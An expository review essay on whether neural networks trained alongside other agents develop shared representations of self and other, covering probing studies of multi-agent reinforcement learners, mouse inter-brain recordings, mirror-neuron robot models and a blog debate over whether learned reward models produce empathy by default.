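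In this design, the learner always estimates another agent's values from its own, but it learns how to translate between their situations. An agent that cared twice as much about everything would behave the same way, so the learner can't tell from behaviour how much the other agent cares. EMOTE therefore assumes that each thing the other agent values has a counterpart that the learner values about equally. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among them.

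### The same weights for every word

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then applies the same functions at every position. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, for instance by copying the subject of a sentence to the position of the verb.

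Compare "I took the cup" with "Bob took the cup". The word "took" has the same embedding in both sentences and passes through the same weights. In simplified form, its activity after one attention head is

$$h = e_{\text{took}} + V e_{\text{subject}}$$

where each $e$ is an embedding and $V$ is a grid of learned weights that determines what the head copies. Suppose the embedding of "I" is (1, 1) and that of "Bob" is (1, −1). If $V$ copies only the first number, the activity at "took" is identical in the two sentences. If it copies only the second, the activity shows who took the cup. The same design allows both, so a transformer has no built-in invariance to who is acting.

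The design does make overlap easy. The same weights can represent taking a cup whoever the subject is, and every sentence about Bob or Alice trains weights that also process sentences about "I". In Weng and Lee's network, by contrast, an agent's own action had separate input weights, which could not learn directly from its neighbours' actions.

Othello-GPT is a transformer too, so it processes Black's and White's moves with the same weights even before training. But its untrained copy had no usable representation of the board, which suggests that weight reuse alone does not produce a shared perspective. Othello-GPT also had an easier task than a language model, because the token for A4 is the same whichever player moves there. A language model receives different tokens for "I" and "Bob", and their embeddings usually start as unrelated random numbers. In ordinary text, "I" also refers to whoever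 is speaking or writing, so a language model can't just treat the word as a label for itself.

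## What do agents trained together learn to represent about one another?

Most network designs neither force self-other overlap nor rule it out, so whether an agent develops it depends on its training. Several research groups have trained agents together and then examined their networks. The agents often learn to represent their partners, but not necessarily in the same way they represent themselves.

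A network can represent another agent without using a shared code for self and other. Suppose two agents each head for landmark A, B or C, independently of one another. In one agent's network, neurons 1–3 stand for its own three possible goals, and neurons 4–6 stand for the other agent's. Separate probes can read both goals perfectly. But the own-goal probe doesn't use neurons 4–6, so in cross-decoding it gets the other agent's goal right only 33% of the time, which is chance.

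### Reading another agent's goal

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to find agents' representations of one another. Three agents moved around a flat surface with three landmarks. Their reward was higher when every landmark had an agent near it and lower when they collided, so each agent needed to pick a different landmark. Each agent's network had two layers of 128 neurons and no memory. Its 14 inputs were the agent's own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

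After training, the researchers ran 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict, from one agent's activity, which landmark each agent would cover at the end. The probes did suspiciously well at first, because each agent tended to go to the same landmark each time. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could score very well by always giving the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner going to a particular landmark.

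In the shuffled agents, probes on the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' destinations 50–70% of the time. They beat chance from the first time step and improved over the episode. Probes on the raw inputs and on the second layer did worse, and probes on the network's output did no better than chance. An agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than the others'.

The first layer computes its activity from the inputs, so it can't add information about them, only make what is already there easier for a linear probe to read. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this to learning, but a layer with random weights can produce some of the same effect, and they did not test an untrained network. "Intentions" may also be too strong a word. The agents had no memory and did not receive the others' velocities, so a network could infer a goal only from current positions, perhaps from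 which landmark was closest to each agent.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the agents represented one another's goals, but no evidence about whether they used the same code for their own, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each agent's goal. Testing the own-goal probe on the other agents' goals would not have settled this. The agents usually went to different landmarks, so the probe would have scored below chance even if the two codes were unrelated.

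Agents with favourite landmarks can also coordinate without inferring one another's goals. When the researchers paired agent 3 with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks, the team covered all three landmarks 78% of the time if landmark 3 was left free, but only 5% of the time if landmark 1 was free and 2% if landmark 2 was. Shuffled agents did about equally well with trained partners and with partners that had fixed landmarks. Whether agents need to represent their partners therefore depends on how they train.

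### The same network under different training

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training conditions directly in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make and serve soup. The agent they studied had a recurrent network of 128 units, whose activity at one step feeds into the next and can serve as memory. Its partners were fixed programs that varied in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served. The agent did not receive these speeds, but at every step it could choose which job its partner did. To choose well, it had to work out which job the partner did faster.

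The researchers paired trained agents with 46 different partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to read the partner's speed from the agent's activity. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner.

Two other agents served as comparisons. One had trained with a single partner, and the other had met the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. Probes did best on the agent that had varied partners and could choose their jobs, and much worse on the agent that could not choose. That agent encoded even less about its partners' speeds than the agent trained with only one partner.

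This experiment can separate the effects of architecture from those of training. All three agents had the same kind of recurrent network, so the network's design can't explain why one encoded more than another. Probing only the first agent would not have ruled out that its information about partners was a side effect of having a memory. Some of it probably was, because the single-partner agent's activity also carried some information about partners' speeds, even though it never had to tell partners apart in training. Presumably a fast partner and a slow one produce different sequences of events for the network to remember.

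The researchers trained five networks for each kitchen and kept the one that earned the most, so chance differences between individual networks could account for some of the gaps in this comparison.

The first agent also seemed to use what it had learned. It was more likely than the baseline agents to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced its partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own location, orientation and whatever they were holding. Blind agents that had trained with partners of varying competence delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. This shows that the blind agents could adapt to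 a partner they couldn't see, although performance alone doesn't reveal what their networks represented.

We can't tell from this study whether the agent used a shared code for its own speed and its partner's. The agent always worked at the same speed, so its network had no variation in its own speed to encode. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept the speed fixed because a faster agent learned to ignore its partner, and a slower one struggled to learn the game at all.

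Varying both the agent's speed and its partner's in the experiment could test for a shared code and for the effect of correlated experience. Some agents would train with partners whose speed usually matched their own, and others with partners whose speed was unrelated to theirs. If correlated experience produces overlap, the first group's representations of the two speeds should overlap more. In the test episodes, the two speeds would have to be independent for both groups. Otherwise, a probe for the agent's own speed would predict the partner's simply because the speeds matched.

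### Activity shared between two brains

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded neural activity from pairs of freely interacting mice and applied the same analysis to pairs of artificial agents. They found what they call a shared neural subspace in both. Despite its name, the term does not refer to a common code for self and other.

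Let $X$ be a table of one mouse's activity, with a row for each neuron and a column for each of $T$ moments, and let $Y$ be the same for the other mouse. Each neuron's activity is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analysis starts from the table

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\,XY^{\top}$$

in which each entry gives the correlation between one neuron in the first mouse and one in the second. A standard method called singular value decomposition then finds the weights $w_X$ and $w_Y$, each of length 1, that make

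$$w_X^{\top}\,C\,w_Y$$

as large as possible. In other words, it finds the weighted sum of the first mouse's neurons and the weighted sum of the second's that vary together most strongly. These two sums make up the first shared dimension. The method then looks for further pairs at right angles to the earlier ones. To exclude coincidences, Zhang and colleagues shifted one mouse's recording in time by 10,000 random amounts and kept only the dimensions that clearly beat the shifted versions.

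Researchers recorded mouse neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. About 30% of the variation in the activity of inhibitory neurons was shared between the mice, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. When a divider separated the mice, their neural activity had no significant shared dimensions.

The artificial agents moved on a 10×10 grid. An "explorer" earned rewards for visiting new squares, and a "chaser" earned them for colliding with the explorer. Each had its own recurrent network of 256 units, with no parameter sharing, and could see the other only when it was nearby. For comparison, the researchers trained non-social agents, which got no reward for collisions and could not see each other. The social agents had significantly more shared dimensions. Non-social agents that were allowed to see each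 other had almost none, so visual input alone did not produce the effect. The network design was the same throughout, so the difference came from training, as in the kitchen experiment.

But the activity of two networks can be correlated without either having a shared code for self and other. Suppose one neuron in the chaser is active whenever the chaser chases, and one neuron in the explorer is active whenever the explorer flees. The chaser chases in 50 of 100 moments. The explorer flees in 45 of those moments and in 5 of the other 50. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.8, so they could easily dominate the first shared dimension, even though each represents only its own agent's action.

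A shared self-other code is a property of one network and doesn't require a second. For example, an animal could use such a code while watching a film. The shared subspace, by contrast, is a relation between two networks at the same time. Its weights $w_X$ and $w_Y$ can select neurons with entirely different roles in the two animals.

Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that the animals and agents represented each other. Classifiers could read a partner's behaviour, such as approaching or escaping, from the activity of social agents but not non-social ones. In the mice, the researchers split each animal's movements into a part coordinated with its partner's and a part that was not. The partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain, a contribution that the animal's own movements can't explain. The shared subspace therefore contains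 information about both self and partner, but the two kinds may lie along different directions within it.

The researchers also disrupted the shared activity in the chasers. If the columns of $P$ are the ten strongest shared dimensions and $h$ is the chaser's activity, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = (I - PP^{\top})\,h$$

before the network chose an action. This deletes whatever lies along those ten directions and leaves the rest alone. The chasers collided with explorers less often, kept them in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of variation along random directions had no significant effect.

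The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* draws, which is that the result is direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The strongest shared dimension carried more information about the partner than the network's activity as a whole did. A chaser that loses this information will chase badly whether or not synchrony itself matters. A stricter control would have removed the same amount of information about the partner from other directions, rather than the same amount of variation.

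### Units that track both agents

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, came closer to finding a shared code. Pairs of mice learned to poke their noses into two ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water, and artificial agents learned a similar task on a grid. Some units in the agents' networks, called "proceed" units, were more active when both agents were close to their ports. "Hold" units were more active when the agent was close but its partner was far away. Both kinds were more common when the agents had to cooperate.

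Removing proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing hold units barely changed that number, but more of the pokes were mistimed, as if the agent could no longer wait for its partner. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

As a simplification, let $s$ be how close the agent is to its port and $p$ how close its partner is. A proceed unit then computes something like $s + p$, and a hold unit something like $s - p$. Swapping the two agents leaves $s + p$ unchanged and flips the sign of $s - p$. So the proceed units would be invariant and the layer as a whole equivariant, like the three-neuron layer described earlier, except that training would have produced both properties.

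Jiang and colleagues identified proceed units by their correlation with both agents' positions, but cooperating agents tend to approach their ports together. A unit that tracked only the agent's own position could therefore be counted as a proceed unit, and removing it might also stop the agent from poking. The network as a whole did carry information about the partner that the agent's own behaviour couldn't explain. To show that single units treat the two agents alike, the researchers would need to move each agent in turn while keeping the other still.

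Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, used a task that removes this correlation. Two agents with separate recurrent networks each received a private state, 0, 1 or 2, drawn at random and visible only at the first step. Each then had to act on its own state and its partner's, which it could learn only through short messages. A linear probe decoded an agent's own state perfectly throughout. A second probe's accuracy in decoding the partner's state rose from chance at the start (0.334) to 0.999 by step 2.

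These scores rule out complete overlap. If a network merely added up identical codes for the two states, it could not tell "mine is 0, my partner's is 2" from the reverse. Even an ideal probe would get the partner's state right only when the two states matched, which happens a third of the time, and in half of the remaining cases. Its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

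Representations of self and partner could still partly overlap, and ordinary cross-decoding could miss the overlap. Suppose neurons 1–3 count how many of the two agents are in each state, while neurons 4–6 record only the agent's own state. Linear probes can read both states perfectly, using neurons 4–6 for the agent's own state and subtracting their values from those of neurons 1–3 for the partner's. Half the neurons respond identically to self and partner, but a probe trained on the agent's own state can use neurons 4–6 alone, in which case it would predict the partner's state only at chance.

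A better test would change the partner's state and the agent's own state one at a time and compare the resulting changes in activity. In this example, changing the partner's state from 0 to 1 changes the six activations by (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The same change in the agent's own state changes them by (−1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two changes is about 0.71, whereas it would be 0 if the network encoded the two states in separate neurons.

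No one seems to have published a test of this kind, or ordinary cross-decoding between self and other, on artificial agents that learned together. Carauleanu and colleagues compared self- and other-related activity in deceptive and honest agents, but they measured the distance between activations. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent learned to read its own internal state from its own emotional expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. Because the designers built in this transfer from self to other, its success doesn't show that a network would develop a shared code on its own. In one environment, even an untrained, random decoder helped the partner survive longer, though by less than the trained one.

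In recordings from the human hippocampus, Chericoni and colleagues found that a left-right classifier trained on where patients were looking also worked on the position of their own circle (0.79) and that of the prey they were chasing (0.62). Some of the transfer between self and prey may therefore reflect a general code for places on the screen, or for where the patient was attending, rather than one specific to agents. Researchers could check for this in artificial agents by including a moving object that is not an agent. If a probe trained on the agent's own position decodes the object's position as well as the partner's, the network has a shared code for location, but not one specific to self and other.

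## When one network must track both itself and another, does it share units or separate them?

A network that tracks two agents at once can use the same units for both or separate units for each. Position is a convenient test case because both agents always have one and a network can encode it the same way for each.

### Two agents with nothing to tell them apart

In 2024, Redman, Acosta and colleagues, in *Not so griddy*, trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means working out a position from a starting point and a series of movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. Each network had 4,096 recurrent units and received four numbers at every step, the direction and speed of each of two agents in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Its activity $r$ changed by the rule

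$$r(t+1) = \sigma\big[W_{\text{rec}}\,r(t) + W_{\text{in}}\,u(t)\big],$$

where $u$ is the list of movements, the $W$s are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each unit.

The network also had 512 output units, which had to imitate place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the agents' positions and $c_i$ is the preferred spot of output unit $i$, its target was

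$$p_i(t) = D(z_1(t), c_i) + D(z_2(t), c_i),$$

where $D$ is large when an agent is close to the spot. After training, the error was below 10 centimetres on nearly half of 5,000 test paths.

Networks that track a single agent develop units resembling cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Grid units fire at evenly spaced points that form a triangular lattice, border units fire along the walls, and band units fire in parallel stripes. In the networks that tracked two agents, grid responses were weaker, while border and band responses were stronger. Some of the best remaining grid units had a honeycomb pattern instead of a triangular one.

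Redman and colleagues found that networks trained to track two agents responded differently from half-sized networks trained to track one. The responses should have been similar if the two-agent networks ran two separate trackers, each with half the units. Single-agent networks made errors of about a metre when they had to track two agents, and further training helped much less if the recurrent weights could not change. The two-agent networks tracked a single agent to within 10 centimetres without further training.

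Some units in the two-agent networks responded to the position of one agent relative to the other, $z_1 - z_2$. Many of the most informative of these units were most active when the agents were close together. Removing these units increased the error more than removing the best grid, border or band units. A unit that responds only to the distance between two agents responds the same way if they trade places, but it represents a relation between them rather than the position of either.

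Redman and colleagues mapped each unit's average activity against the first agent's position and then against the second's to test whether the same units represented both agents. The two maps were nearly identical. The researchers were not surprised, because the loss did not distinguish between the agents. The final readout also ignored identity. A program sorted the most active output units into two clusters, then matched the clusters to the agents in whichever order gave the smaller error.

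The equations may provide an even stronger reason. The network's starting activity is $W_{\text{back}}\,p(0)$, where $W_{\text{back}}$ is another set of learned weights and $p(0)$ is the summed place-cell pattern. This sum contains both starting positions but doesn't indicate which agent is where. Because of this input code, swapping the agents' starting positions leaves the starting activity unchanged, whatever the weights are. Later inputs label each agent's movements, but movements alone don't reveal a position. The network therefore had almost no way to develop a unit for the first agent's position alone, and an untrained network should have matching maps too, at least at the start of each path.

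Redman and colleagues summed the targets partly because many hippocampal neurons respond to the positions of both self and other, though they say complete mixing is almost certainly an oversimplification. Neither agent was really "self" either, since the network received equally accurate information about both. Animals feel their own movements but have to estimate those of others by watching. Redman and colleagues expect that adding noise to one agent's movements would make the networks more like those that track a single agent.

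### When the network must report who is where

A second study required the network to tell the two agents apart. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, trained simulated agents to search mazes together. One part of each agent consists of two recurrent networks of 128 units each. One network processes the agent's own movements and the other processes its partner's, which the agent estimates from what it sees. The program adds their activities unit by unit,

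$$h_{\text{joint}} = h_{\text{self}} + h_{\text{partner}},$$

and passes the sum to a layer of 256 units. Separate outputs then predict the agent's own position and heading, its partner's position and heading, and the distance between them.

Some units responded only to the agent's own position, others only to its partner's, and a third group to both. There were also units for short, medium and long distances between the agents. Removing 20 of the distance units made the predicted distances less accurate than removing 20 random units did. The proportion of units specialised for self or partner rose during training as the network's errors fell.

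Fang and colleagues conclude that partner-specific units emerge from the need to predict a partner. They may be right, but their design also makes such units hard to avoid. If the two recurrent networks used the same code for position, their sum would be identical for "I am at A and my partner is at B" and for the reverse, so the separate outputs could not both be reliably right. Training therefore has to make the two codes different. There was also little pressure to save units by sharing them, because the layer that Fang and colleagues call a bottleneck has twice as many units as each network that feeds it.

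The units that responded to both agents don't necessarily encode both in the same way. Such a unit might be active when the agent is in the north of the maze or when its partner is in the south. Testing for a shared code would require comparing the locations that activate each unit for the two agents.

In both studies, the task largely determined whether the network shared units. Redman and colleagues' task made the agents almost impossible to separate, while Fang and colleagues' task required separating them. A more informative experiment would label each agent's starting position but keep the summed targets. The network could then use separate units but wouldn't have to, so the task would not force any sharing. Varying the number of units would show whether networks with fewer units share more, as the compression explanation predicts.

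### Frog and Toad

In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for units that respond both to an agent's own distress and to its partner's. The agents play a simple computer game in which Frog and Toad cross a landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player gives it some energy. The landscape scrolls only if both players keep moving, so when one is stuck, the other eventually has to stop too.

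Random play produced about 6 million different game states, each written as 100 numbers. Wyrick wrote a function that labelled each state with roughly the best move for Frog, which could hop, jump for a fly, leap five squares or help Toad. The networks learned to predict these labels, so they always played as Frog. Wyrick trained 50 configurations, most with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and saved over 3,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a network at different stages of training.

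To measure overlap, Wyrick compared each unit's average activation when neither player was in distress with its average when only one was. If $\Delta^F_n$ is the rise in unit $n$ when Frog is in distress and $\Delta^T_n$ is the rise when Toad is, the index for a network of $N$ units is

$$\text{CMNI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\big(\Delta^F_n,\ \Delta^T_n\big).$$

Taking the smaller of the two rises means that a unit scores highly only if it responds to both players' distress.

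Wyrick examined one network in detail. It had two hidden layers of 17 units and chose the labelled move in 92.1% of test states. Four units in the first layer, including unit 7, responded to both players' distress, while unit 9 responded only to Toad's. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical unit for comparison.

| Player in distress | Unit 7 | Unit 9 | Hypothetical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
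| Neither | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Frog only | 0.054 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| Toad only | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.09 |

Unit 7 adds about 0.037 to the sum in the index, its rise for Toad. (Elsewhere Wyrick gives 0.044 for its response to Frog's distress, but this doesn't change the smaller rise.)

A hypothetical unit shows how the input code could produce such a pattern. The game codes a hopping Frog as 4, a hopping Toad as 5, and either player in distress as 9. Suppose the unit adds the two players' numbers, multiplies the total by 0.01, subtracts 0.09, and outputs zero if the result is negative. When both players are hopping, the total is 9 and the unit's activation is 0. If only Frog is in distress, the total is 14 and the activation is 0.05. If only Toad is in distress, the total is 13 and the activation is 0.04. If both are in distress, the total is 18 and the activation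 is 0.09.

This hypothetical unit responds only to large numbers, yet its values for one player in distress are close to unit 7's. All four of Wyrick's mirror-like units also respond in the same order: least when neither player is in distress, more to Toad's distress, more still to Frog's, and most to both. The real units also receive other inputs, including the terrain, and unit 7 responds more strongly to joint distress than the hypothetical unit does. Still, the shared 9 could explain much of the overlap.

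Wyrick deliberately used the same number to represent either player's distress. When both are in distress, the network can't tell from these numbers which is Frog, and Wyrick argues that this uncertainty encourages shared representations. Wyrick compares it to philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. In Wyrick's theory, the players' dependence on each other and limited network size also contribute. Separating these influences would require a version of the game with different numbers for the two players' distress and another in which a stuck partner doesn't matter, but Wyrick reports neither.

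There is no untrained network for comparison either. With random weights, some units would have positive weights on the squares where the players stand and would respond to a 9 from either player. The nearest substitute is a set of checkpoints that still performed poorly. Two of these networks had 11 units per layer and the same learning rate. After one pass through the training data, the one with two hidden layers had a loss of 0.057 and an index of 0.0123, while the one with three had a loss of 0.077 and an index of 0.0003. This suggests that the input code alone doesn't guarantee a high index. But the networks differed in depth, and even the weaker one had already trained on a great many examples.

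Like squared error, the index grows with the overall size of the activations, so comparisons between networks or between stages of training are uncertain.

In the training run that Wyrick plots, the index peaked early, about when the loss fell below 0.06, then declined steadily as the loss continued to fall. Wyrick attributes this to a network needing flexible, shared representations most when it is just becoming competent. The network may also have been learning to distinguish whose distress it was dealing with, since Frog should often act differently when Toad is stuck than when Frog itself is. That would fit the argument, discussed in the next section, that overlap fades with learning. A change in the size of the activations could also have contributed to the decline.

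The detailed network used both shared and separate units to choose its moves. Its four mirror-like units connected strongly to a second-layer unit that favoured leaping, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. Unit 9, which responded only to Toad, connected strongly to two units that favoured helping. One of these, which Wyrick describes as a basis for affective empathy, also received signals from three of the mirror-like units, but its strongest input came from unit 9. It hardly responded to Frog's own distress, rising only from 0.0028 to 0.0033, compared with 0.0096 for Toad's. Wyrick inferred these pathways from the weights and did not remove units to see whether Frog would stop helping, so the claim that shared distress leads to help remains untested.

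### When self and other look alike only at first

The players in Wyrick's game shared a code for distress throughout training. In *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011) proposed that human infants temporarily have something similar because their vision is blurred, and they built this idea into a model for a robot.

The process starts with motor babbling, in which the robot makes varied movements and learns which motor command goes with which visible motion. Nagai (2012) explains in *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System* that immature vision has low resolution in both space and time, so the robot's own movements and similar movements by a person look the same at first, and it links its commands to both. As its vision sharpens, it begins to distinguish them, partly because its own movements follow its commands more predictably than a person's do. But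 its commands remain linked to the person's movements.

Suppose the robot receives the command "move left" and its hand immediately moves left at 10 centimetres per second. A person copying it moves left half a second later, at 13 centimetres per second. If the robot's vision detects only the general direction of motion over a whole second, the robot puts both motions in one category and links the command to that category. When sharper vision later splits the category in two, both new categories start with the same link to the command. In the neuron with two weights described earlier, this would amount to starting with one weight and copying it into $w_1$ and $w_2$.

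Nagai and colleagues present their model as an improvement on the associative account, in which correlated experience creates mirror neurons. They object that models based on that account use sensory input so simplified that they can't tell self from other. In those models, the overlap between self and other is already in the input code. The input to Nagai and colleagues' model also hides the difference at first, but the difference later becomes visible, so the robot can learn to relate others to itself and still distinguish them from itself.

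Later work from the same line of research examined what affects this process. In *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012) had the robot group the motions it saw into categories, and sharpened its vision once those categories had settled. Baraglia (2012) found that human-like movements, which vary from one repetition to the next, led to stronger links between the robot's commands and another's movements.

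In this model, the overlap between self and other depends on both design and experience. The robot's blurred vision makes self and other look alike regardless of what it has learned. Once its vision is sharp, only learned weights maintain the overlap, and further experience could change them. One testable prediction is that a robot with sharp vision from the start should link its commands mainly to its own movements, unless other people's movements often coincide with them. The robot results show that blur can produce the overlap, but not whether it does so in infants.

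### Separate networks for watching and acting

Similar codes can also appear in networks that share no units. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, compared two separately trained models, one that recognises actions in videos and one that controls a simulated robot arm. The tasks came from 18 families, such as opening drawers and stacking cups, with 249 variations in all.

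To compare the two models, the researchers froze both and trained a linear map for each that moved its representations into a common space. In held-out examples, the nearest neighbour of one model's representation among the other's belonged to the same action more than 60% of the time. This alignment rose quickly early in training and was higher for actions that the models recognised or performed successfully.

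So a good deal of alignment arose without training for it, but this result is weaker than finding one code for self and other. The linear maps can rotate and stretch each model's activity to make the two match, and the original activities may be quite different. Language may also account for much of the match. The arm's model receives an instruction such as "open the top drawer" as input, and the video model learns to match videos to the same instructions, so both could align by representing the sentence. The videos also showed the same kind of simulated robot doing the same tasks, so there wasn't really another agent to observe. Videos of people, or of a robot with a different body, would make a better test.

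Zhu and colleagues then trained the two models together with an explicit alignment objective. For a batch of $B$ actions, let $u_i$ be the video model's representation of action $i$ after its linear map, and let $e_i$ be the arm model's. In one direction, the added loss for action $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,e_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,e_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar actions. A second term does the same in the other direction.

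This loss is low only if the representations of matching actions are more alike than those of mismatched ones. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, a cosine of 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.7 for the mismatched pair gives a loss of 0.13. Raising the mismatched cosine to 0.9 as well increases the loss to 0.69. A model therefore can't satisfy the objective by making all its representations alike. Shrinking them doesn't lower the loss either, because cosine doesn't depend on vector length.

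The objective raised average accuracy at recognising actions from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the arm's average success rate from 85.3% to 88.8%. The gains were uneven: success at sorting shapes, for example, rose from 49.3% to 66.7%, while success at sliding a block fell from 86.7% to 82.7%.

The benefit also depended on which actions Zhu and colleagues treated as the same. For the figures above, they paired examples with the same instruction, even if the objects were in different places. When they kept the same $\tau$ but paired any two examples from the same family, such as opening the top drawer and opening the bottom one, recognition was no better than without alignment (71.6%), and the arm's success rate barely improved (85.7%). The broader pairing encouraged the models to ignore differences that mattered for both tasks.

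## Does overlap in concepts carry over into what a system values?

A network could represent eating the same way no matter who eats, and still treat only its own meals as rewarding. Researchers disagree about whether shared concepts lead to shared value. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argued that they tend to, so that mammals, and perhaps some future AI systems, have empathy by default. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replied that learning would soon remove any value that carried over. Both pieces are blog posts that argue from theory, and Millidge calls his "pretty speculative".

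### Millidge's argument

An animal's world model, the part of the brain that learns to predict sensory input, represents each situation with the activity of a vast number of neurons. Rewards, such as sweetness or relief from pain, amount to only a few numbers. An animal can't try every situation its world model can represent, so it needs a reward model, a learned function that uses the world model's representation of a situation to predict how rewarding it will be. Planning also requires a reward model, because it involves comparing situations the animal has only imagined.

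Millidge's next premise is that a world model which compresses its input well should code "I eat" and "she eats" in similar ways, because much of what there is to know about eating is the same whoever eats. On this view, mirror neurons are no more surprising than cells that respond to an object wherever it appears.

The last premise is that the reward model generalises smoothly, so it gives similar predictions for similar codes. If it has learned that the animal's own meals are rewarding, it will also predict some reward from another animal's meal. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". The prediction is wrong, because the animal gets no food from another's meal, but it could make even an animal with purely selfish rewards act as if others' experiences mattered.

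The argument doesn't apply to every intelligent system. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, can look up the exact value of any situation and doesn't need to learn a reward model. According to Millidge, it could simulate a person's distress in detail and be unmoved by it. The argument also doesn't require a designer to program a swap between self and other, as Empathic DQN's programmers did.

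Millidge argues that a world model could avoid empathy altogether only if it were completely self-centred, with one concept of eating for oneself and an unrelated one for everybody else. Duplicating every concept this way would take at least twice the storage and data. This is a good argument against complete separation. But in the earlier example of a network that tracks ten actions, a single extra neuron was enough to mark who was acting. A reward model might need only one such neuron to distinguish the system's own meals from other people's.

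### Tofu and feta

Byrnes's main example is tofu and feta. They look alike and are both easy to pick up with a fork, so their representations in the brain presumably overlap. Yet liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta, because they have tasted both and formed separate opinions.

Byrnes argues that "I eat tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eats tofu" are easy to tell apart, because only the first leads to a taste and a full stomach. A world model that confused them would make terrible predictions, so it has to encode them differently. Each time Ahmed eats, the reward model predicts some reward, none arrives, and the model is corrected. After enough corrections, it assigns value to eating tofu oneself but none to Ahmed eating it.

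Byrnes accepts that some value may carry over at first. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the baby feels no hug, and the reward model learns from the error. In Wyrick's Frog and Toad game, the mirror index peaked early and later declined, which fits this pattern, although the index measured responses to distress rather than value.

Byrnes thinks the conceptual overlap survives. Thinking about Ahmed's tofu and thinking about one's own still activate many of the same neurons, including those for tofu, because the world model depends on them. In Byrnes's view, nothing similar preserves motivational overlap, in which another's experience is itself rewarding or unpleasant. He thinks evolution may have built social instincts from the conceptual overlap, but that they would need some further mechanism.

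The comparison with feta is less convincing for some experiences than for others. Everyone who eats feta learns how it tastes, but people who look away whenever someone else is hurt have fewer chances to learn that the injury doesn't hurt them too.

### A reward model with two weights

A very small reward model shows when each of them is right. Let its prediction for a meal be

$$\hat r = a + b\,m,$$

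where $m$ is 1 if the meal is one's own and 0 if it is someone else's. The weight $a$ is the value of any meal, and $b$ is the extra value of eating it oneself. After a meal with actual reward $r$, gradient descent on half the squared error makes the changes

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(r-\hat r), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(r-\hat r)\,m.$$

Suppose both weights start at zero and the model trains only on its own meals, each with a reward of 1. Every meal then changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. With $\eta = 0.1$, both are 0.1 after one meal and 0.18 after two, and they level off at 0.5. The model now correctly predicts 1 for its own meals, but it also predicts 0.5 for anyone else's, which is Millidge's proto-empathy. The model had no data to distinguish meals being rewarding in general from meals being rewarding only when they are its own, and gradient descent split the credit equally.

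If the model also observes others' meals, with a reward of 0, the first one lowers $a$ from 0.5 to 0.45. The model's own next meal is then slightly better than predicted, which raises $a$ to 0.455 and $b$ to 0.505. If the two kinds of meal keep alternating, $a$ falls to 0.26 after ten of each and 0.05 after fifty. Eventually $a$ reaches 0 and $b$ reaches 1, as Byrnes predicts.

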